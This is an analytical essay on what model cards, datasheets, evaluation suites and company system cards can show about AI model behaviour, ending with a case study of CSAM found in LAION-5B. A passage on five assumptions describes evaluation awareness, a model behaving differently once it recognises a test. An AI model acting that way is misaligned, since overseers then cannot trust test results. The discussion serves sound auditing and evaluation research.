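# Model cards, datasheets and evaluation suites in place of audits: what they can and cannot show about model behaviour

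## What an audit is, and the documents used in its place

Model cards, datasheets and evaluation suites are the main public sources of information on how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. A model card is a short structured document in which a developer reports a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A datasheet answers a set of questions about how a dataset was put together, what it contains and how people should use it. An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tests that researchers run on a model to score it. Regulators, customers, journalists and academics rely on all three because they can seldom examine a model, or the company behind it, themselves. Such an examination would, under certain conditions, be an audit. In practice, model cards, datasheets and evaluation suites serve many of the purposes of an audit, and how well they do so depends on how much a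 reader has to take on trust.

### What makes an examination an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies a set of criteria (wording reproduced in *Audit*, an entry in the European Union Agency for Railways' online glossary). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) similarly defines an AI audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria.

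One of Cen and Alur's comparisons is the fuel economy of new cars, which American manufacturers must disclose and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit. The audit needs a criterion fixed beforehand, here the disclosed figure, and evidence that someone other than the manufacturer has gathered or checked. It ends in a conclusion that buyers can rely on without testing the car themselves.

Financial auditors follow the same logic under stricter rules. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires management to accept a duty to give the auditor unrestricted access to staff. It also requires an auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance to disclaim an opinion or withdraw if a qualified opinion would not be enough.

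ISO allows internal audits, which an organisation's own staff can carry out as long as they bear no responsibility for the activity being audited. These audits can be serious, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of them.

A test is at most part of an audit. If a laboratory finds that a chatbot answers 83% of a set of medical questions correctly, someone still has to decide which uses, if any, that score is good enough for.

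### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They observed that systematic errors in commercial face recognition and other systems had surfaced only after release, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and later worked with others to measure how much worse such systems performed on darker-skinned women. The systems' documentation, where any existed, would not have warned buyers about these errors.

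Their remedy was a record of one to two pages to accompany each released model, under nine headings:

- Model details: who built it, when, which version and what type of model it is.
- Intended use, including uses the developer considers out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (a camera, say) and environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: what the developer measured, and at what decision threshold.
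- Evaluation data.
- Training data. The template concedes that a developer may be unable to give much here, and then asks for basic facts about the distribution of groups in the data.
- Quantitative analyses: the results, for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations.

The quantitative analyses are the main purpose of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each group separately, and for intersections of groups such as older men or younger women, because an average over everyone can hide a failure that affects only a few people.

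One of their two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, and split the results by age and gender. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, meaning that the model was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed a larger share of their smiles. From these differences, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown, they concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and would do best at jobs like picking out "fun moments" from an album, where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence.

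In the same card, Mitchell and colleagues list race and skin type among the factors likely to matter, but they did not test for them because they had no public set of smile photographs with those labels. The caveats section records this omission. The template separates relevant factors from evaluated ones so that readers can see such gaps.

Their other example covers two versions of a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", while the fifth did much better. A card for one version would therefore have misled users of the other, and the authors asked for a new card with every release. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy rely "on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term,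 and named third-party audits as one of the other tools that people would need.

### Datasheets

Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards to be used alongside an earlier proposal for documenting data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues made that proposal in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first appeared as a draft in March 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They argued that a dataset shapes the behaviour of every model trained on it, much as a faulty capacitor affects a whole circuit.

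Gebru and colleagues sort their questions into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Under composition, for instance, the dataset's makers state whether the data are a sample of something larger and, if the sample is representative, how they verified that. Under collection, they state whether the people in the data knew about it and consented. Under uses, they name tasks the dataset should not be used for. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no and opposed automating the answers, because they wanted the makers to think about what they were doing while there was still time to change it.

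The questions in a datasheet partly reflect what companies were prepared to answer. The authors tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so they spread them among the other groups of questions. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions directly about regulatory compliance with requests for relevant facts.

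Gebru and colleagues claimed less for datasheets than some later readers have. They did not intend them "to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition", or offer them as a demonstration of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. Makers who scrape a dataset from the web may know little about who is in it.

### Evaluation suites

Scores look more like measurement than any other part of the evidence. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a suite, usually called HELM, that shows both what scores can do and how much they depend on the evaluator. The models it tested are long obsolete, but its design set a pattern for later suites.

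Before HELM, developers chose their own tests. Liang and colleagues at Stanford, who built HELM, selected 16 core scenarios (a scenario is a task in a given subject area and language) and found that models had been tested on only 17.9% of them on average. The papers that introduced two prominent models, T5 and one from Anthropic, had no test datasets in common, so readers could not compare the models' results. The HELM team tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised the average coverage to 96%. They used seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, bias and toxicity, and measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of metric and scenario.

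Some of the results show that scores depend heavily on how a model is tested. Details of the prompt, the text that puts the question to the model, could move accuracy from 30% to 80% for the same model on the same scenario. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on the standard wording and 38.9% when the researchers introduced disturbances such as typing errors. A score published without an account of how the questions were put therefore omits something that may change the result by 50 points.

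Liang and colleagues published their prompting method, along with every raw prompt and answer. They made a taxonomy of what one might want to test and marked what they had left out, including every language other than English. They also admitted that they knew little about how many of the test questions the models had already seen in training. This is about as open as an evaluation suite gets, and outsiders ran it. It still isn't an audit, because it compares models without setting a score at which a model is fit for some purpose. When a developer runs a suite on its own model and publishes only the totals, the evaluation is no longer open or independent.

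### From model card to system card

A product is usually more than a model. It may have input and output filters, standing instructions, and several models behind one name. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a Meta paper by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, proposed "System Cards" to describe a system's components and how they interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* announced a prototype for everyday users.

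The leading AI companies use the name "system card" for a different document, the long report that a company publishes with a new model, covering capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. According to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on a software vendor's blog, OpenAI may have issued the first such card with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate the model's safety risks before deployment.

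Model cards have grown from one or two pages to several hundred. The card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Not every section has become more detailed, however. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government agency NTIA, contrasts Meta's card for LLaMA, which broke the training data down by source and percentage, with the card for LLaMA 2, which mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data.

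Even in a long card, readers must check carefully which system a given number describes. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a reasoning model, a router that chose between the two, and smaller fallback versions. According to the newsletter article *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the main evaluations in its card covered only particular models in that system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards.

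The companies also revise the cards after publication. Two days after its June release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a list of corrections, including to figures labelled with the wrong model's name. In September OpenAI (2026) changed GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a health test, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Both companies deserve credit for announcing the changes, but readers of the first GPT-6 card had little chance of spotting the mistake because only OpenAI could inspect the test setup.

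### Three kinds of access

What an examiner can find out depends on their access to the system. Most people in the field now describe that access with the vocabulary set out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

Black-box access lets an examiner only send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine or alter the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values those weights produce as the model handles a particular input), and train the model further to see whether a dormant ability emerges. Partial forms of access lie between these two. Outside-the-box access covers non-public sources of information about the model, such as training data, code, internal test results, records and staff.

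Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. By the same analogy, a system card is the manufacturer's own report on its crash tests. A published document gives none of the three kinds of access. (Casper and colleagues do count a model card as a very limited form of outside-the-box access, but their category is broad enough to include public documents.) Anyone with an account on a public chatbot has a kind of black-box access, but it comes from the product and covers only the version on sale, with its filters and model combined. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue for much more.

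### Why outsiders fall back on documents

Developers have reasons for keeping examiners out, and some of them are good. Cen and Alur think the training procedure may be the most valuable intellectual property attached to a commercial model, and the law often protects it. California's consumer privacy act, for example, does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. Access also creates security risks, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a full description of a safeguard helps people trying to break it. Training data may contain personal information. Auditors, for their part, have limited money and few people with the right expertise, and a deep examination costs more than a shallow one.

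*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable models as of December 2025. When developers let assessors see non-public information, they typically did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Most assessors got only black-box access, though government institutes in the United States and Britain had tried deeper access.

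Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. They wrote the paper to argue for more auditing, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in finding current assessments inadequate. But they also negotiate for access themselves and know what they get. They object that public information rarely allows a reader to tell exactly what conditions a developer ran a test under, whether the conclusions generalise, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

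### Five assumptions between a document and behaviour

Suppose a system card says that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests. To predict from this how the model will respond to a stranger tomorrow, a reader has to make five assumptions.

1. The developer looked. Somebody put harmful requests to the model, say 1,000 of them, and counted 990 refusals. Otherwise the 99% might be a design target, or a figure left over from the previous model.

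2. The developer reported fully and truly. Perhaps it ran five sets of requests, on which the model refused 99%, 97%, 95%, 91% and 78%, and printed the best. The count behind the line would be accurate and the impression it left would be wrong.

3. The tested model is the one in use. The developer may have trained the model further between the test and the release, or tested it behind a filter that some customers do without. A refusal rate for one configuration may not hold for another, even if both run on the same weights.

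4. The tests cover the behaviour claimed. With 990 refusals in 1,000, the ordinary statistical margin (at 95% confidence) is narrow, from about 98.2% to 99.5%. But that margin applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If those were all in English, bluntly worded and one message long, the figure has no bearing on a user who writes in another language or works up to the request over twenty messages. Persistence matters as well. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of 63%. (Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be well above or below that.)

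5. The model acts in use as it did under test. Imagine that 1,000 strangers send exactly the same 1,000 requests from ordinary accounts. The coverage is now perfect, and the model might still refuse fewer of them, if something about the original test gave it away as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Each assumption is useful only if the ones before it hold, so modest doubts add up. A reader who was 90% sure of each and treated them as independent would be about 59% sure that all five hold.

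Different kinds of access help an auditor check different assumptions. Internal records and conversations with staff can establish whether the developer looked and what it left out. An auditor with access to both the tested and the deployed weights, filters and settings can check whether they match. Black-box access is enough to try requests that the developer never thought of. The fifth assumption is harder to check, because anything an auditor sends to the model is itself a test, which the model may recognise. An auditor with white-box access can at least search the activations for signs that the model has recognised the test.

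## Model cards on Hugging Face and from the leading companies: what is filled in and what a blank means

Readers can begin to check the first two assumptions, that the developer looked and that it reported fully and truthfully, without using the model. They can read many cards and count what developers include.

### The Hugging Face cards of 2022

In *What's documented in AI?*, Weixin Liang (not the Liang who led HELM), Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied model cards on Hugging Face, a leading public site for sharing AI models. On 1 October 2022 the site held 74,970 models. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

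The researchers wrote a program that searched each card for keywords to work out which of the usual sections it contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they made the model but not how well it worked. Even among the most popular models, fewer than half the cards had an evaluation section.

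The sections that did exist were often thin. Model-building software appeared to have automatically inserted the text of 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections. Among the Limitations sections, 30.1% discussed the data (such as biased sources or narrow coverage) and 27.2% discussed the model (such as the longest text it could take in). Disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production", appeared in 11.6% of all Limitations sections but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. They may protect the developer, but they give a user nothing to test. Results in the Evaluation sections tended to be averages over a whole test set, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to change.

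Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card affects a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team posted the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They compared the models' weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that they did not change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second, of 16, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

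The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. A good card may attract users, but the larger batch showed no sign of it. Downloads also don't measure whether a card is accurate.

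### More recent counts

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 Hugging Face cards for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often only in passing. These rates are much higher than those from 2022, but the samples differ too much to show a trend, and a bare mention was enough to count as present. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for how to use the model, so a keyword search like that of Liang and colleagues could easily miss some of them.

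Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models, including those of the leading companies, on how complete their public documentation was. Software searched the web for each item on a weighted list, and three language models voted on whether the item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on documentation of tests for deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 in total.

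Such scores depend a great deal on the scorer. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards from the leading companies, about 476,000 words in all. They report that Grok 4.6 was the first xAI model to come with an extensive card. Yet Mamirov and colleagues had placed xAI in their top group months earlier, based on what their software found online.

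The best-known ranking of this kind is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It fell partly because Stanford made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. The paper reports that companies tend to publish results of capability and risk tests but disclose much less about their methods, the role of outsiders, and how far the test questions overlap with the training data. Without knowing the overlap, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

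### Following the links

All these counts have to settle where a model's documentation ends. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, measured how much a reader misses by stopping at the card. They took 26 models that can write computer code, from ten publishers, and looked for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, wages and emissions. A language model gave each document a score from 0 to 5 on each aspect. A document earned one point for mentioning the subject at all and five if it also gave something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. (On a sample, these scores matched those of human annotators exactly in about three cases out of four.)

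The cards alone averaged 1.77. Including the technical papers, dataset cards, code repositories and publishers' pages they linked to raised the average to 2.82 and cut the share of complete blanks from 55% to 34%. So in nearly two out of five cases where a card had nothing on a subject, a linked document had some information.

Carbon emissions are the clearest example. Hugging Face provides a field for them, but none of the 26 model cards included it. Yet the technical paper for OLMo 2, an openly documented model, gives 131 megawatt-hours of electricity and about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training the 7-billion-parameter version. One automated inventory tool found that paper but did not read it, and recorded the energy figure as missing. The linked papers also show that the developers reported emissions for the first two generations of OLMo but not for the third, a change that can't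 be seen from the cards.

Links can also mislead. The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that gives emissions only for the two smaller models in the family, with the 15B figure promised for later. The cards for two Qwen models link to repositories that now describe a newer generation. A careless reader would mistake evidence about these other models for evidence about the model on the card, and the third assumption (that the tested model is the one in use) would then be false.

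### What an auditor may infer from a blank

If a model's card has no child-safety results, the developer may not have run the tests, may have run them and withheld the results, or may have reported them in another document. An auditor can check the last possibility with little effort by reading everything the card links to and confirming that those documents describe the same version of the model. Xu and colleagues found no further evidence this way for Kimi K2.7 Code or Phi-2.

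It is harder to tell whether a blank means that the test was not run or that the result was withheld. If developers publish good results more often than bad ones, a blank makes a bad result more likely but does not establish one. In a made-up example, a quarter of 100 models would fail a certain test. Developers run the test on 60 of them, and 45 pass. They publish 40 of the passes and 3 of the 15 failures, which leaves 57 models with a blank: 40 untested, 5 with an unpublished pass and 12 with an unpublished failure. If the untested models would fail at the same rate as the rest, 10 of them would fail. In total, 22 of the 57 models with a blank, or 39%, would fail, compared with 3 of the 43 with a published result, or 7%.

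The blank is therefore a reason to think worse of the model, but it is weak evidence of concealment, since most of the blanks in this example come from developers who never tested for the problem. The evidence is weaker still if developers also have reasons to withhold good results. A company may withhold the details of a biological weapons test whatever the outcome, because the questions could help an attacker. Where the law requires an entry, a blank may also break the law. An auditor needs the developer's internal records or access to its staff to find out why an entry is blank.

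### Why a complete card can describe a bad model

A completeness score goes up when a developer writes more, regardless of how the model behaves. Xu and colleagues found two documents that earned full marks on fair wages: the StarCoder paper, which reported paying data workers $7.30 an hour, and an NVIDIA dataset card, which named the standards its contractor uses to set pay but gave no wage. On this scale, a developer that documented paying a dollar an hour could also get full marks. The researchers say they measured the strength of the disclosure, not the practice behind it.

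Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, give a similar warning about their own tool, which combines published test results from many sources into standard records. They say its completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers none.

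When a setting is missing, readers can't find out why two scores disagree, though the omission doesn't make either score wrong. Reuel and colleagues could compare different organisations' figures for the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the figures differed by more than their 5% threshold. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second figure.

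### What a reader needs in order to check a safety test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what a report must contain so that outsiders can judge a safety test. It covers one kind of test, sets of questions that probe whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

- Relevance: the danger the test addresses, the results that would confirm or rule it out, and an example question with an answer.
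- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how the developer checked the marking.
- Elicitation, meaning the effort to draw out the model's full ability: the exact version, the safeguards switched on at the time, and the prompts and tools.
- Performance: averages, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how well people do on the same test, or another comparison if that isn't feasible.
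- Interpretation: the conclusion, what would have overturned it, any notable disagreement, and how long the reviewers had before release.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. They stress that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

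Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they scored, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more companies, and the other seven were met by none. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

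One of their cases shows how a test's format can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which would suggest that o3 was no more capable in this area. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, the test's maker, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every right answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. To its credit, OpenAI had stated which format it used, so outsiders could work out why the two comparisons differed.

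Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond weapons in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. These Oxford researchers want NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, to hold safety claims to at least the standard it applies to ordinary results. They divide the claims into five types and list what a reader would need for each. The last column is their judgement of common practice, not a count.

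| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, marking method and rubric, model version | Prompts, instructions to markers, reason for the pass mark |
| Effect of alignment training | Training cut toxic output by 80% | Training settings, reward model, test code, original model | Reward model and test code |
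| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Outside testers found no weapons help above the threshold | Protocol, the threshold and reasons for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and reasons for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to bypass its safeguards | The attempts, the model's written principles, rubric, model version | The attempts and the rubric |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, markers' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent testers |

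Their rule for secrecy is sensible. Authors should publish the evidence for a claim if they safely can, and otherwise show it to reviewers in confidence. If they can do neither, they may still mention the claim, but may not use it to support a conclusion that the model is safe enough to release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues regard the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example of the most cooperative disclosure now available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, published evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied largely on internal methods to evaluate capabilities, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety results.

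### Checking one claim from 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model its "most aligned model". Campsie and colleagues cite the phrase as an example of a very important claim that is hard to compare across companies. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of STREAM's criteria to carry over to other fields, and those criteria work well for alignment tests, which STREAM was not designed to cover.

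A reader would need to know which behaviours OpenAI counted. A model might lie about unfinished work less often than its predecessor but ignore users' restrictions more often. Which of the two is "more aligned" depends on how OpenAI weighs lying against disobedience, so the report has to give the weights as well as the tests. An example of each test would show whether the test resembles real use.

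The claim also compares models, so the older ones must have been run on the same tests with the same settings. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores after finding that it had misconfigured the runs. The number of trials matters too. Suppose Astra took a forbidden action 3 times in 1,000 trials and its predecessor 6 times. If the two models were equally prone to it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in Astra's favour about one time in four.

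Finally, the reader would want to know who or what graded the answers, how often that grader agreed with people, and what result would have stopped OpenAI from making the claim. Even good answers to all of these questions would show only that Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models on OpenAI's tests. Astra might still not be aligned enough for a particular job, because the best model in a series can be unsafe.

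### Whether writing a card changes the writer

Defenders of model cards and datasheets argue that filling in the document may make developers notice problems in time to fix them, even if no outsider reads it. Gebru and colleagues hoped for this effect. It is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

The most direct evidence is a small experiment by Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They asked 16 people who had built models to improve an incomplete model card, and later to update it after developing a new model. Eight used DocML, a tool that describes what belongs in each section, offers examples and points out empty sections. Three of them added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight working without the tool did.

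This is encouraging but weak evidence. Three of the 16 people added such notes, and there is a one in ten chance that all three would be in the tool group by luck. The experimenters had also told both groups about model cards beforehand, so they tested the prompts rather than the effect of having to write a card.

The tool also didn't help people fix mistakes. The researchers had planted three discrepancies between the card and the code, which gave each group 24 chances to correct one. The group with the tool corrected 9, and the group without it corrected 10. Bhat and colleagues would have preferred to watch developers over a long period, but judged this infeasible because so few were using model cards.

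Automation may weaken any such effect. Software wrote most of the environmental sections in Hugging Face model cards, which spared developers the effort of thinking about the subject. Liang and colleagues still welcome the software because it shows an emissions figure to people who might never have looked for one.

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people in 2023 who work on AI policy in law and civil society. The interviewees valued model cards and similar documents, but many feared that companies would document the models they were proud of and not the ones that posed the most risk. A reader who studies only the published cards would not notice this, because a count of blank fields leaves out models that have no card.

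## The LAION-5B datasheet: what inspection of the data found

A developer can fill in every field of a document and still be wrong, and readers can discover the errors only by inspecting what the document describes. They can seldom do this for training data. The best-known exception is LAION-5B, a public set of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, which the non-profit LAION began releasing in March 2022. It came with a datasheet, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

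### How LAION filtered the images

LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected images that had alt-text, the written description a page supplies in case the image can't be displayed. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A matching image and text get similar embeddings. The team dropped every pair whose similarity fell below a threshold, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

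They also used CLIP to filter out illegal content, but the paper describes this in only one sentence. Schuhmann (2021) gives the fullest account in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, the announcement of a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. The filter compared each image with a list of category words, some of them sexual, and labelled the image "NSFW" (not safe for work), "UNSURE" or "UNLIKELY". It then dropped any image labelled "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if the caption contained words related to children or teenagers, or if the image's embedding was close to those of such words.

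Under this design, an image that the program wrongly labelled "UNLIKELY" apparently never reached the check for children. When the team examined 3,456 samples by hand, they found 12 sexual images, of which the program had correctly tagged four. At that rate, roughly a million sexual images in LAION-400M would have had the wrong tag, though an estimate based on eight misses could easily be off by a factor of two. Schuhmann thought the problem unimportant because such images made up less than 1% of the data. He also called the filter very conservative because many of the images it dropped were harmless, but these false alarms do not show how many illegal images got through.

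For LAION-5B, the team trained a better classifier, which gave each image a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They kept legal but offensive images in the dataset, along with their scores, so that users could decide what to exclude.

### What the datasheet disclosed

The datasheet in the appendix to *LAION-5B* acknowledges that the dataset contains sexually explicit, racist and abusive content, and explains that LAION kept it for safety researchers. It also acknowledges that people in the photographs might not have agreed to their being uploaded. In answer to a question about unsuitable uses, it says that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it was.

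None of the datasheet's answers mentions illegal content or child abuse. LAION did answer the closest question, which covers material that might be offensive, insulting or threatening. Gebru and colleagues had dropped direct questions about legal compliance from their template on lawyers' advice. The datasheet also omits a warning LAION gave in its 2021 announcement, that it could not guarantee Common Crawl was free of potentially illegal images. 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders knew abuse material might end up in their datasets.

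The same appendix also makes the much stronger claim that the safety tags give confidence that a generative model trained on the data would not produce "unexpectedly unsafe images". This is hard to reconcile with the datasheet's own advice against relying on the tags to make a safe subset.

### The Stanford search

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December 2023. To find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), he relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints computed from images, which can be checked against child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of a file, while PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, also recognises slightly altered copies. Thiel also searched for images with embeddings close to those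 of known abuse images, and used classifiers to identify possible new ones.

Nobody on the Stanford Internet Observatory team looked at the images. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported matches to the responsible American organisation, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that the search found more than 3,000 suspected items of child sexual abuse material, of which outsiders confirmed 1,008.

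That is about one link in 5.8 million. Even if all 3,000 suspected items were genuine, a person who inspected 3,000 random images from LAION-5B would have had about one chance in 650 of seeing any of them. LAION validated its collection with ordinary spot checks, which were very unlikely to find the problem. Finding it took a search aimed at this kind of material, using lists that only specialist organisations hold.

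### Hateful captions

Academics had been inspecting LAION's data for longer. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and two colleagues found pornography and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M, and LAION responded by improving its tagging for LAION-5B. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined the captions, which LAION's creators had not analysed.

They wanted to know whether hateful content became more common as the dataset grew. They took 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, which has about 2.3 billion image-text pairs. They then used a program to score each caption for how hateful, targeted (at particular people or groups) and aggressive it was, and counted a caption if any of the three scores exceeded 0.5.

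| | LAION-400M | English part of LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of captions flagged | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

The rate rose by about 15%. The most cautious comparison, between the top of the first interval and the bottom of the second, gives a rise of 12%. The number of flagged captions rose much more, to around 8 million, because the set was over five times as large.

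The comparison between the two datasets is more convincing than the absolute rates. One of the paper's examples of a hateful caption, scored 0.902, is a partisan headline about government spending going to illegal immigrants, which many readers would not call hate speech. A program that over-flags both datasets equally would still reveal a difference between them. It is less clear that size caused the difference. LAION also loosened its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two releases, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation.

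They also tested LAION's safety score, which is based only on the image. About 0.24% of the image-caption pairs with a safe rating had captions that were probably hateful. Some inoffensive pictures had captions describing sexual violence against women. A user who filtered at LAION's recommended threshold would have kept these pairs.

### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. In its statement, LAION (2023) said that the sets contained links, not images, and that it had applied "rigorous filters" before release. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before the report, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair because the links stayed in circulation in the meantime.

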